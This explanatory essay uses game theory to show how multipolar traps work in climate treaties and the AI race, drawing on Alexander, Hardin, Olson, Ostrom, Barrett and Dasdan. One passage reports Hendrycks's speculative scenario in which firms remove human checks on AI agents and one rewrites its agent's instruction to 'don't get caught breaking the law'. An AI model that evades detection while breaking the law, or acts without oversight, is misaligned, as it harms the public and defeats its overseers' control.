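# Multipolar traps: why competitors who see a shared danger still fail to hold back, in climate change and AI

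## What a multipolar trap is, and the games behind it

A multipolar trap is a situation in which each of several actors gains by pressing ahead with something harmful, although all of them would prefer that everyone hold back, and none can safely hold back alone. Climate change is the usual example. A country that burns coal keeps the whole benefit of cheap power but shares the damage with the rest of the world, so its government can go on burning coal while wishing that every government would stop. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) see something similar among the companies and states competing to build the most capable systems, where a developer that slows down to work on safety may lose its place to one that does not.

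Researchers disagree about whether the climate and AI cases work the same way, and much of the disagreement is about which game the actors are playing. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A few small games, each with two actors and two choices, can describe most of the rival positions. In each game, an actor can either hold back, giving something up to reduce a danger everyone shares, or press ahead.

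A multipolar trap needs three conditions. Each actor must do better by pressing ahead, at least while it expects the others to do so. Each must also prefer a world in which everyone holds back to one in which everyone presses ahead. Finally, there must be no authority that can impose a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every competitor. States usually have no such authority above them. As the political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) pointed out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, governments cannot hand final control over their conduct to anyone else, so they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. Companies within one country do have a government that could bind them all, but it could not bind their foreign rivals.

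The actors must also recognise the harm. A government that burns coal because it does not believe in global warming is making a mistake, which better information may correct. In a trap, the actors already have that information. Bruns (2018) observed in *From Tragedy to Win-win* that people who share a pasture, a fishery or an atmosphere may know what they would gain by cooperating, and each may still prefer to add one more animal or burn a little more fuel. Opponents of a moratorium on superintelligent AI similarly argue that racing remains each state's best choice even when both sides accept that the race could end in catastrophe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe this argument and dispute it.

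### Where the term comes from

The phrase comes from Scott Alexander's 2014 blog essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which uses Moloch, a demon in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, as a name for whatever keeps such arrangements going when everybody hates them. Alexander begins with an imaginary country that has two rules. Every citizen must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks out against it or fails to enforce it. Every citizen wants the shocks to end, but each continues because the others will kill anyone who stops, for fear of being killed themselves.

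A more realistic case in the essay is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which earns $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, nobody makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If all the farmers run one, they earn $700 each. Then one farmer switches his filter off and earns $999, while the rest earn $699. Others copy him. Once four hundred have switched off their filters, the polluters earn $600 each, less than when everyone filtered, and the farmers who still filter earn $300. Even so, no polluter has a reason to switch his filter back on, since it would cost him $300 a month and save him $1.

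The two stories differ in whether anyone gains by cheating when everyone else cooperates. On the lake, a farmer does, even if he is certain that all the others will keep their filters running. In the country of electric shocks, if everyone stopped at once, nobody would have any reason to start again. Alexander uses the same name for both, and goes on to argue that competition eliminates those who hold back.

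The word "multipolar" has a longer history. Scholars of international relations call a world multipolar if it has more than two centres of power, and bipolar if it has exactly two. EA Forum (2021) traces a looser sense, which covers any world with more than one centre of power, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). This sense is convenient for game theory, since a trap needs only two actors. In Bostrom's field, the word describes one situation that might follow once machines far exceed human intelligence. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines a multipolar outcome as one in which no single agent controls most of the resources. Bostrom had already named the opposite condition in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to put down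 any threat to its own supremacy. Bostrom thought one reason to want a good singleton is that it would solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve.

### Payoff tables and four basic games

A payoff table shows what each actor gets from every combination of choices. One actor picks a row and the other picks a column, neither knowing the other's choice. The cell where the row and column meet gives a number for each actor, and higher numbers are better. If the actors play only once and each combination of choices has a certain outcome, only the order of each actor's numbers matters, so a payoff of 2 against 1 leads to the same choice as 200 against 1.

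A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for an actor whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. For example, two people on opposite ends of a seesaw are in an equilibrium if neither can get off without hurting the other or themselves.

The best-known of these games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which pressing ahead is dominant and yet both actors do worse than if both had restrained. In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both go to prison for longer than if both had kept quiet. Each actor most prefers to press ahead alone, then for both to restrain, then for both to press ahead, and least prefers to restrain alone. The Stanford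 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each actor only has to know its own payoffs, whereas standard game theory assumes that actors are rational, know each other to be rational and know each other's preferences. Since pressing ahead is better in either case, knowing what its rival intends would not change an actor's choice.

In a trust dilemma, each actor restrains itself if it expects the other to, and presses ahead if it does not, so the only obstacle to restraint is uncertainty about what the other will do. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies the term to a race for superintelligence; the older name is the stag hunt. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters who go after a stag together get 2 each. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag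 alone gets 0. The game has two equilibria, both hunting the stag or both hunting hares, and in either one neither hunter has a reason to switch alone. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt*, described the game as a tension between risk and mutual benefit. He also allowed a variant in which hare hunters do slightly better when the others hunt the stag, which the worked example below uses.

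Two other games, Harmony and Deadlock, contain no trap. In Harmony, restraint is dominant, so everyone holds back out of self-interest and nobody needs a treaty. Oye's example is a world of free traders who each believe that open borders are best for their own country regardless of what others do. (Oye defines Harmony slightly differently, by whether an actor would rather be the only one to hold back or the only one to press ahead.) In Deadlock, at least one actor prefers that everyone press ahead. If the Soviet Union and the United States had both preferred an arms race to arms control, Oye wrote, conflict would have been inevitable, and it would make no sense to speak of a failure to cooperate.

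### A worked example

One small model can produce the prisoner's dilemma, harmony and deadlock, and changing the shape of the harm turns it into a trust dilemma. Two actors each choose whether to restrain or press ahead. An actor that presses ahead gains g but inflicts the shared harm h on each of them. Where the damage is uncertain, h is the expected damage, which is the size of the loss times its probability. An actor that presses ahead alone also takes a prize, w, from its rival, so this part of the game is a zero-sum contest. The values below illustrate the model with easy arithmetic and are not estimates of anything in climate policy or AI.

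| | Rival restrains | Rival presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor restrains** | 0, 0 | −w − h, g + w − h |
| **Actor presses ahead** | g + w − h, −w − h | g − 2h, g − 2h |

*The actor's payoff comes first in each cell, the rival's second.*

If the rival restrains, the actor gets g + w − h by pressing ahead and 0 by restraining. If the rival presses ahead, the actor gets g − 2h by pressing ahead and −w − h by restraining, and the difference is again g + w − h. Pressing ahead is therefore dominant whenever h is smaller than g + w. If both actors press ahead, each gets g − 2h, which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint whenever h is larger than g/2. The game is thus a prisoner's dilemma when h lies between g/2 and g + w. It is a deadlock when h is below that range and harmony when h is above it.

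| g | w | h | Press ahead alone | Both restrain | Both press ahead | Restrain alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | Deadlock |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | −4 | 0 | −12 | −8 | Harmony |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | −12 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |

When there is no prize and the harm is 3, an actor that presses ahead gains 4 but does 3 worth of damage to itself and another 3 to its rival. The total damage of 6 is more than the gain, but the actor bears only half of it, so pressing ahead still leaves it better off by 1. This is free riding in its simplest form, where each actor would like to benefit from the other's restraint without holding back itself.

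When the harm rises to 8, the trap disappears. An actor's own share of the damage it causes is now twice what it gains, so it holds back. It would do so even if its rival did not, because holding back would leave it with −8 and going ahead would leave it with −12. The actors need neither an agreement nor trust. On a hopeful reading, a growing danger eventually becomes large enough that self-interest alone makes competitors hold back.

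A prize of 6 brings the trap back, with the harm still at 8. Pressing ahead alone is now worth 2, and the actor that restrains alone loses 14, of which 8 is damage and 6 is the lost prize. The harm would have to exceed 10 to remove the trap again. The prize adds nothing to the two actors' combined payoff in any cell of the table, because w only moves from one to the other, and if both press ahead neither gets it. Its only effect is to raise the level of danger that the two will knowingly accept.

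The model also shows that a warning can be accurate and widely believed without changing what actors do. Actors respond to the harm they believe in, so a warning makes them stop only if it raises that figure above g + w. Suppose there is no prize, g + w is 4, and the true harm is 3, but both actors think it is 1. They believe they are in a deadlock, in which racing suits them both. If scientists convince them of the true figure, they will wish they could both stop, but each will still race because 3 is less than 4. If the true harm were 8, learning it would lead both to stop.

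With more than two actors, a wider range of harms produces a trap. For n actors and no prize, the range runs from g/n to g, because all n contribute to the damage each one suffers. Alexander's lake is an example. A farmer gains $300 by switching off a filter, and each polluter costs every farm $1. With a thousand farms, any harm between 30 cents and $300 would produce a trap.

### When one actor is enough to cause the whole harm

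In the table above the harm adds up, so two actors who press ahead do twice the damage of one. That is a reasonable first approximation for greenhouse gases, but a poor one for a disaster that happens once and affects everybody, such as the release of a single AI system that nobody can control. In the next example, one actor who presses ahead is enough to cause the whole loss, H, and a second adds no further harm. With g = 4, w = 6 and H = 12, the payoffs are as follows.

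| | Rival restrains | Rival presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor restrains** | 0, 0 | −18, −2 |
| **Actor presses ahead** | −2, −18 | −8, −8 |

If the rival restrains, the actor does best to restrain as well, for a payoff of 0 rather than −2. But if the rival presses ahead, the disaster will happen anyway, so the actor does better to press ahead too and collect what gains it can, for a payoff of −8 rather than −18. This is a trust dilemma. It has two equilibria, one where both restrain and one where both press ahead, and both actors much prefer the first.

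The change comes entirely from whether the harm adds up or one presser is enough to cause all of it. When the harm adds up, an actor that joins in makes matters worse by h, and a large enough h will stop it. When one presser suffices, an actor whose rival is already pressing ahead makes matters no worse by joining in, so its advantage from doing so is g + w, however large H is. In this second case, greater danger can make restraint safe between actors who trust each other, but it can never make restraint dominant. Bruns describes the relations between these games as swaps in the ranking of outcomes. Swapping an actor's best and second-best outcomes turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and then swapping the two worst turns the stag hunt into a game without conflict. Raising h past g + w makes both swaps at once, while raising H past g + w makes only the first.

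We can calculate how much trust the actors need, provided that the payoffs measure how much better one outcome is than another and not just their order. Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint then has an expected payoff of −18(1 − p), and pressing ahead has −2p − 8(1 − p). Restraint is the better choice when p is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent, which is a demanding standard. In general, p must be above (g + w)/H. H is 12 here. If it were 100, the threshold would be 10 per cent, and a fairly suspicious government could reasonably choose restraint.

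Disagreement about the size of the danger can quickly turn a trust dilemma into a race. Suppose one actor believes that H is 12 and the other believes that it is 8. For the less worried actor, pressing ahead alone is worth 4 + 6 − 8 = 2, so it presses ahead whatever the other does, although by its own reckoning mutual restraint would be better than the −4 it gets from a race. The more worried actor would hold back if the other did, but it knows the other won't, so it presses ahead too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a game of this kind a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma because, unlike in the ordinary one, the bad result depends on what each actor knows about the other.

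Disaster may instead strike only when both actors press ahead. With the same numbers, an actor that presses ahead alone gets 10 and its rival gets −6, while each gets −8 if both press ahead. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each actor wants to press ahead alone, but would rather give way than have both press ahead. A threshold, a level of emissions or capability beyond which catastrophe becomes likely, can therefore produce either a trust dilemma or a game of chicken, depending on how many actors it takes to cross it.

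### Ways out of the basic games

Economists would fix a bad game by changing its payoffs. A large enough fine on pressing ahead would lower g enough to end the prisoner's dilemma, but this is hard to do where nobody has the authority to collect fines. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Four of them are about payoffs: a large shared gain when all restrain, a small loss from restraining alone, a small advantage from pressing ahead alone, and a large shared loss when all press ahead. The other is trust, which is p in the calculation above. The paper explicitly assumes that many companies would prefer a safer level of risk than competition allows. Without that preference, the companies would be in a deadlock and would have no collective problem to solve.

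In the worked example, a smaller prize w helps on two of these counts, because w is both what a competitor wins by pressing ahead alone and what its restrained rival loses.

Repeating the game is another way out, as Nash noticed almost as soon as the game existed. Early in 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the players sometimes held back. In his comments on the experiment, Nash described a strategy for a game with no fixed last round, in which an actor holds back until the other side presses ahead and then presses ahead forever. If both actors follow it and another round is likely enough, neither gains by pressing ahead first. With g = 4, w = 0 and h = 3, an actor that presses ahead first gets 1 in that round and −2 in every later round, so restraint is the better choice as long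 as the chance of another round is greater than one in three.

The strategy depends on two conditions that are built into the arithmetic. Each actor must be able to see what the other has done, which Oye identifies as a condition for reciprocity to work. There must also be a next round. A country that emits too much this year can face retaliation next year, but a catastrophe, or a lead that no rival can ever close, leaves little chance to respond.

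### Telling the games apart

Two rivals who are both pressing ahead may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the international conflicts that scholars had used them to explain. Oye turned this warning into a rule for diagnosis. An observer who sees conflict should consider deadlock before asking why a common interest failed to produce cooperation, and one who sees cooperation should consider harmony before asking how the actors overcame the temptation to defect.

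A race looks the same from outside in three of the games. Both actors press ahead in a deadlock, in a prisoner's dilemma and, if neither trusts the other, in a trust dilemma. The games differ in how the actors would behave in circumstances that may never arise. An actor in a trust dilemma would stop if it could be sure that its rival had stopped. An actor in a prisoner's dilemma would keep going, but it would accept a common rule that held both of them back. An actor in a deadlock prefers the race and would refuse even that rule, though it might well say in public that it was only waiting for the others.

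## The view that both cases are the same trap

Many writers think the differences between these games matter less than what the cases have in common. They see climate change, AI competition, overfishing and arms races as the same problem with different actors. If they are right, a method that rescued a fishery might also work on AI companies, and the slow progress of climate diplomacy is a bad sign for AI treaties.

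The best-known statement of the problem is *The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the ecologist Hardin (1968), which describes a pasture open to every herdsman. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds of selling it, which Hardin scored at nearly +1. The extra grazing damages the pasture, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so his part of it is only a fraction of −1. He therefore keeps adding animals, his neighbours do the same for the same reason, and together they destroy the grass. In the terms of the worked example above, this is a prisoner's dilemma with many actors and no prize.

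Hardin meant the pasture to stand for many other problems. He opened with the nuclear arms race, quoting two scientists, Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, who thought that military power was rising while national security fell, and that technology offered no way out. He then discussed ocean fisheries, crowded national parks and pollution before turning to population growth, his main concern. A polluter puts something into the commons instead of taking something out, and his share of the damage costs him less than cleaning up his waste would. Nobody can fence the air as they would a field. Hardin also thought that private property encouraged pollution, because a factory owner whose land extends to the middle of a stream finds it hard to see why he may not dirty the water there. His account of pollution applies to carbon dioxide without any changes.

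Hardin had little faith in appeals to responsibility. He pointed out that nobody expects to stop bank robbers by appealing to their better nature, and he saw no reason to treat other users of a commons differently. He wanted "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning taxes, fines and prohibitions that most of the people affected had accepted.

### Group size

Three years earlier, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) had explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* why groups often fail to act on a common interest. Suppose a shared benefit is worth V to a whole group and costs C to provide, and one member receives a fraction F of it. That member will pay the entire cost alone if F × V is greater than C. Take a benefit worth 100 that costs 10. In a group of five equal members, each would receive 20, so any one of them would gain by paying for it. In a group of fifty, each would receive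 2, so nobody would pay, even though the group would be better off by 90.

Olson concluded that large groups act together only if someone compels the members or gives each of them a private reward for contributing. He thought this explained why trade unions wanted compulsory membership and why farmers' organisations sold insurance. When members differ in size, the largest may provide the benefit because its own share is big enough to make that worthwhile, and the smaller ones then get it without contributing.

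Olson's argument supports the single-trap view, but it also gives a reason to expect the cases to differ in difficulty. Nearly two hundred governments take part in climate talks, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, so on numbers alone the companies should find it easier to agree. Their small number helps only if they care more about the shared danger than about beating one another.

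### Competition as a filter

Hardin and Olson explain what a self-interested actor will choose, and Alexander adds an argument about which actors survive. In one of his examples, rats colonise an island with so much food that they have time to relax and make art. They breed until the island can feed no more of them. Some rats then give up art to spend more time looking for food, and the artists get less to eat and die out. This can happen even if no rat prefers a world without art. Any value that can be given up for an advantage is at risk in the same way, because competitors who give it up displace those who keep it.

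This mechanism differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which actors press ahead because they prefer the result, so changing what they want could change what they do. In Alexander's argument, an actor who has a change of heart is eliminated and the others carry on. Hardin had made the same point about appeals to conscience. If a government asks people to have fewer children, only the conscientious comply, and if children take after their parents, each generation contains fewer people who would listen.

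But selection takes time, and it takes longer when the advantage is small. If careless firms start with a tenth of a market and grow by 10 per cent a year, while careful ones grow by 5 per cent, the careless firms will need about 47 years to reach half the market. If the growth rates are 100 and 50 per cent, they will need less than eight. The argument also requires losers to shrink or vanish. Companies do go bankrupt, but a government that cuts emissions may lose some industry and still be there in fifty years. So the argument seems much stronger for companies in a fast-growing industry than for states in climate talks.

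In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, applies the idea to AI systems as well as to the people who build them. He argues that evolution needs only a population whose members vary, pass on their features and differ in how well they spread. AI agents could meet all three conditions, because companies will adapt them to different jobs, later versions will resemble earlier ones, and businesses will copy whatever works best.

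Hendrycks illustrates the process with a story he calls speculative. Companies first use AI agents for emails and advertising, with people checking the results. After months without a correction, the companies drop the checks to save money. They then give the agents vaguer goals, along with bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. A firm that keeps people in charge is slower and more expensive, so it loses business. A less scrupulous company replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", and its agent does better because it has more options. Even if some developers build AIs that care about people, Hendrycks expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them. He adds that AI generations could last minutes, which would make selection far faster than in biology.

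Whether that follows depends on what the competition rewards. If customers, insurers or courts punish firms whose agents break the law, more lawful agents will spread. Hendrycks allows for this, since he proposes regulation and other institutions to change which AIs succeed, but it means that the tendency he describes depends on conditions that governments can change. The blogger Zvi, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, objects to Alexander more broadly, arguing that competition wears away every other value only when it is close to perfect, which most real competition is not. Firms have spare profits and customers who stay loyal for reasons other than price, and this slack can let them keep a principle for a long time.

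Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, another blog essay, disputes the assumption that everyone is completely selfish, and suggests that 95 per cent selfishness would be enough to change the outcome. In Alexander's lake of a thousand fish farms, a farmer who gives his neighbours' losses 5 per cent of the weight he gives his own will count the damage from his waste as about $51 a month instead of $1. But a filter costs $300 a month, so he will still switch it off. He would need to give his neighbours' losses a weight of about 30 per cent before he kept it running. A little altruism therefore removes only the traps in which restraint requires a small sacrifice. And if profits decide which farms survive, a farmer who runs his filter is at a disadvantage of $300 a month.

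### Five conditions and a score

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) is the most explicit attempt to show that the cases share one structure. Ali Dasdan, a consultant, wrote it to explain why rising productivity has not brought shorter working hours. He lists five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy. There must be at least two independent actors. Each must choose between restraint and pressing ahead, and pressing ahead must harm the others. Pressing ahead must also be each actor's best choice whatever the others do. Yet all must prefer an outcome where everyone holds back to one where everyone presses ahead. Finally, something must hinder enforcement, such as the lack of a central authority, the difficulty of checking what others do, or the inability to make credible promises.

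The third and fourth conditions matter most, because together they make the game a prisoner's dilemma, however many actors there are. The fifth is meant to explain why the actors do not simply sign a contract. Dasdan finds all five in overfished commons, arms races, space debris, antibiotic resistance, climate change and AI.

He also grades how strongly each condition applies, counting Low as 10, Medium as 100, High as 1,000 and Extreme as 10,000. The Tragedy Index is the geometric mean of the five numbers (the fifth root of their product). The climate change grades below come from the December 2025 version. The last column is an alternative that Dasdan offers for readers who doubt that AI could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe.

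| Condition | Climate change | AI | AI, milder case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent actors | High | High | High |
| Harm to others | High | High | High |
| Dominance | Medium | Extreme | High |
| Worse outcome for all | High | Extreme | High |
| Difficulty of enforcement | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| **Tragedy Index** | **631** | **3,981** | **1,585** |

AI ranks highest because Dasdan gives it three Extreme ratings. He rates dominance as Extreme because an actor who falls behind might never catch up, and collective loss as Extreme because it could include human extinction. On enforcement, he compares AI with chemical and nuclear weapons, which governments have partly controlled. Inspectors can visit declared chemical plants and account for nuclear material, but developers can copy software instantly and hide training runs, although large data centres are partly visible. He also thinks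 that civilian and military AI are practically inseparable, so limiting one would mean sacrificing some of the other.

The grades are all Dasdan's own judgements, and he calls the index a heuristic. Its large numbers exaggerate the differences between the cases. Since every grade is a power of ten, the index is ten raised to the average grade, counting Low as 1 and Extreme as 4. AI averages 3.6 and climate change 2.8. The December version describes AI as orders of magnitude harder, but 3,981 is only about six times 631. If each grade were worth twice the one below, AI would be only 1.7 times as hard. Raising a single grade by one step multiplies the index by about 1.6, and the revision of November 2026 puts climate change at 1,000, exactly one such step above 631. The milder case for AI is also just one step above that revised figure. AI still ranks as harder after these changes, but the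 size of the gap depends on choices that other researchers could reasonably make differently.

The fourth condition has a more serious problem. The index rises with the size of the collective loss, on the grounds that failure then does more harm. But the prospect of greater harm can make cooperation easier. In the previous section's worked example, a large enough harm ended the trap. A second measure in the revised paper supports the same conclusion. It is the ratio of what an actor gains by cheating on universal restraint to what everyone gains from that restraint, so a worse catastrophe, such as extinction, lowers the ratio and makes restraint easier to sustain, even though it raises the index.

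It is also unclear whether all of the cases meet the dominance condition. Dasdan includes bank runs, but a depositor who is confident that everyone else will leave their money in the bank has no reason to withdraw his. That is a trust dilemma, and deposit insurance largely solved it by giving depositors the assurance they lacked. For AI, Dasdan concedes in the revised paper that his argument for dominance is informal. He notes that Katzke and Futerman regard a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, and leaves the question open. The five conditions are a useful checklist, but ticking all of them for a new case already assumes which game the actors are playing.

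### Whether a trap needs an outside authority to break it

If all these cases are one trap, and self-interest and good intentions both fail, the natural conclusion is that somebody has to impose restraint from above. Hardin wanted coercion that people had agreed to. Alexander, quoted in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, described the political choice as a tradeoff between "discoordination and tyranny", and he ends his essay hoping for a benevolent superintelligence to end destructive competition everywhere. Dasdan considers a single global AI project, which would end the race because there would be no competitors left, but worries that it might do more harm than the race itself. Rival states would also have to agree on who controlled the project, which is a similar coordination problem.

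The political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged this conclusion in *Governing the Commons* (1990), which used real cases to examine how people had shared a pasture, forest, fishery or irrigation system for generations without ruining it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade any citizen to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Villagers could count the cows, and the official who collected the fines kept half of each one. Near Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best spots. After a decade of trial and error, they listed the fishing locations and assigned them by lot each September. Each boat moved one place along every day, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. The fisher whose turn it was at a spot would be there to notice anyone who tried to take it.

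Neither group was playing Hardin's game, because its members could talk, make rules and watch one another. The encyclopedia article *Tragedy of the commons* credits Ostrom with showing that local communities could manage this without regulation from above, work for which she received a Nobel Prize in 2009. She also studied failures, including other Turkish fisheries where the users had never managed to agree on rules. From the comparison she drew eight design principles that the lasting cases tended to share:

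- It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to what they contribute.
- Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
- Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
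- The government accepts their right to organise.
- Large systems consist of smaller ones, with rules at each level.

Monitoring matters so much in repeated games because restraint is harder to sustain when cheating can go unnoticed. In the previous section's example, with a gain of 4, a harm of 3 and no prize, two actors who always noticed each other's cheating could sustain restraint if the chance of another round was above one in three. By a formula in Dasdan's revised paper, the required chance rises to one in two if an actor notices cheating only half the time, and to five in six if it notices one time in ten. At Törbel, anyone who walked up to the pasture could help keep the required chance low by spotting cheating.

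Ostrom's evidence refutes the claim that users can never govern a commons themselves, but most of her communities lived under governments that recognised their rules, and some could go to court. Her evidence therefore does not show that users can govern a commons without any authority in the background. Arms control is a better test of whether cooperation is possible without one. States have achieved what Dasdan calls substantial though imperfect coordination on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, with no world government to compel them.

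The usual reply to Ostrom is about scale. A village can turn away a stranger's cows, but no group of countries can keep another country's emissions out of the air. AI has no fixed list of users either, since new developers can enter and train models in buildings their rivals will never visit. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom and her colleagues acknowledged the problem and listed what makes global commons harder to manage, including the number and variety of people involved, the speed of change, and the rule that a state is bound only by treaties it has accepted. They added that a village whose rules fail can learn from another village, but there is only one globe to experiment on.

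She still did not think that climate policy had to wait for a global authority. In a 2010 article on polycentric systems (arrangements with many centres of decision at different levels), she argued that cities, firms and households could start cutting emissions at once, partly because they would gain from cleaner air and lower fuel bills. Every tonne of emissions they avoid reduces the damage a little. The argument is harder to apply to AI if one reckless developer is enough to cause the whole catastrophe, because everyone would still be exposed to that developer even if all the others were careful.

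## The view that climate change is a free-rider problem between states

Economists who model climate treaties have mostly been less hopeful than Ostrom. They accept that a country may gain something by cutting emissions on its own, but they expect it to cut far less than is needed to limit climate change.

As an illustration with made-up figures, suppose a country replaces a coal plant with a cleaner but more expensive one, at a cost of $40 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. Its own taxpayers and electricity customers pay the $40, but every country shares the benefit. If a tonne does $100 of damage worldwide and 2 per cent of that falls on the country that closed the plant, the country has spent $40 to save itself $2. The world gains $60 overall, but the government has to justify a $38 loss to the people paying the bills.

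The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives an early example. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for the world to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to cut their own emissions by that much, but none did. By 2004 global emissions had risen by 32 per cent. Barrett adds that when a country acts alone, some of the benefit can be lost because high-carbon industries tend to grow in countries without limits.

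The incentives may be even worse over time. In the models in *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a country that builds fewer wind farms today will probably emit more tomorrow, and the others will then find it worthwhile to cut more. Every country therefore has a reason to invest too little and let the others make up the difference.

### How many states will sign

A treaty could solve the problem if states joined and stayed, but no authority can compel them to. The treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied such treaties with two models and found in both that they achieved little when many countries shared the resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, reached a similar result with much simpler mathematics.

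In a basic version of the 1998 model, each of N identical states either abates (cuts its emissions) or does not. Abating costs a state c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of b. No state abates alone because c is greater than b, but all would be better off if all abated because c is less than N × b. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier worked example, with many actors and no prize. Here c is the gain from pressing ahead, and b is the harm that one actor does to each actor.

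The states first decide whether to sign. The signatories then choose together what is best for them as a group, and the others each choose for themselves, so they never abate. Barrett assumes that signatories always keep their promises in order to see whether states would still stay out of a treaty if no signatory cheated on it.

If k signatories abate, each gets k × b − c. They will abate only if this is more than the 0 they get when nobody does, so k must be greater than c/b. The stable treaty has the smallest number of members that meets this condition. With 100 states, b = 1 and c = 2.5, that number is three.

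| Signatories | Do they abate? | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | Yes | 1.5 | 4 |
| 100 | Yes | 97.5 | – |

Three states sign the treaty. If one of them left, the remaining two would get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would fall from 0.5 to 0. Each member therefore stays. An outsider receives 3 without abating. Joining would raise the number of states abating to four but cost the outsider 2.5, leaving it with 1.5, so it stays out. A treaty of four would not last, because any member could raise its payoff from 1.5 to 3 by leaving while the other three continued.

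The threat that holds the three together works because the other two would prefer to stop if one left. A treaty of all 100 could contain the same threat, but nobody would believe it, because after one departure the other 99 would still be getting 96.5 each and would have to give all of that up to punish a single free rider.

The three members get 0.5 each and the 97 outsiders get 3 each, for a total of 292.5. If all 100 states abated, each would get 97.5 and the total would be 9,750, so the treaty achieves 3 per cent of the possible total. Barrett points out that the decision to sign is a game of chicken, in which each state would rather stay out but will sign if too few others do. If the states announced their decisions one after another, the first 97 would refuse and the last three would sign.

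### Why the largest treaties achieve so little

Raising the cost of abatement makes the treaty bigger. The following results are all for 100 states with b = 1.

| Cost of abating | Signatories | Total gain if all abate | Total gain from the treaty | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 9,850 | 197 | 2% |
| 2.5 | 3 | 9,750 | 292.5 | 3% |
| 10.5 | 11 | 8,950 | 984.5 | 11% |
| 50.5 | 51 | 4,950 | 2,524.5 | 51% |
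| 99.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

Every state signs only in the last row, where abatement costs almost as much as it is worth and universal cooperation would bring the world a total gain of 50. When cooperation would bring nearly 10,000, two or three states sign. Barrett concluded that a treaty can hold all the world's countries only "when a global agreement isn't really needed". The paradox concerns how many states sign and what share of the possible gain they achieve, not the absolute gain, which in this table is highest when about half of them sign.

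The problem disappears if the cost falls below 1, because each state then gains by abating alone. Barrett thinks industrial countries were roughly in this position on the ozone layer. A ban on the chemicals that destroy ozone was worth so much more to each of them than it cost that they would have wanted one even if nobody else had followed. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 still had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to non-members, which it did with payments and a threat of trade restrictions. Some delegates then proposed it as a model for climate talks, but Barrett warned that skilful negotiators could not repeat its success if the payoffs were worse.

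Real governments also choose how much to abate, as they do in a model Harstad works through. Each unit of abatement gives every other country a benefit of 1. The cost to the country that abates, net of its own benefit, rises with the square of the amount. Each member of a treaty makes the cut that is best for the group. With three members, each cuts 2 units at a cost of 2 and receives a benefit of 4 from the others' cuts, so it is 2 better off. If it left, the other two would cut less, but it would still receive 2 without cutting anything, so it would gain nothing by leaving. With four members, each is 4.5 better off but could get 6 by leaving. No treaty of more than three can therefore last, and changing the costs or benefits doesn't alter that number.

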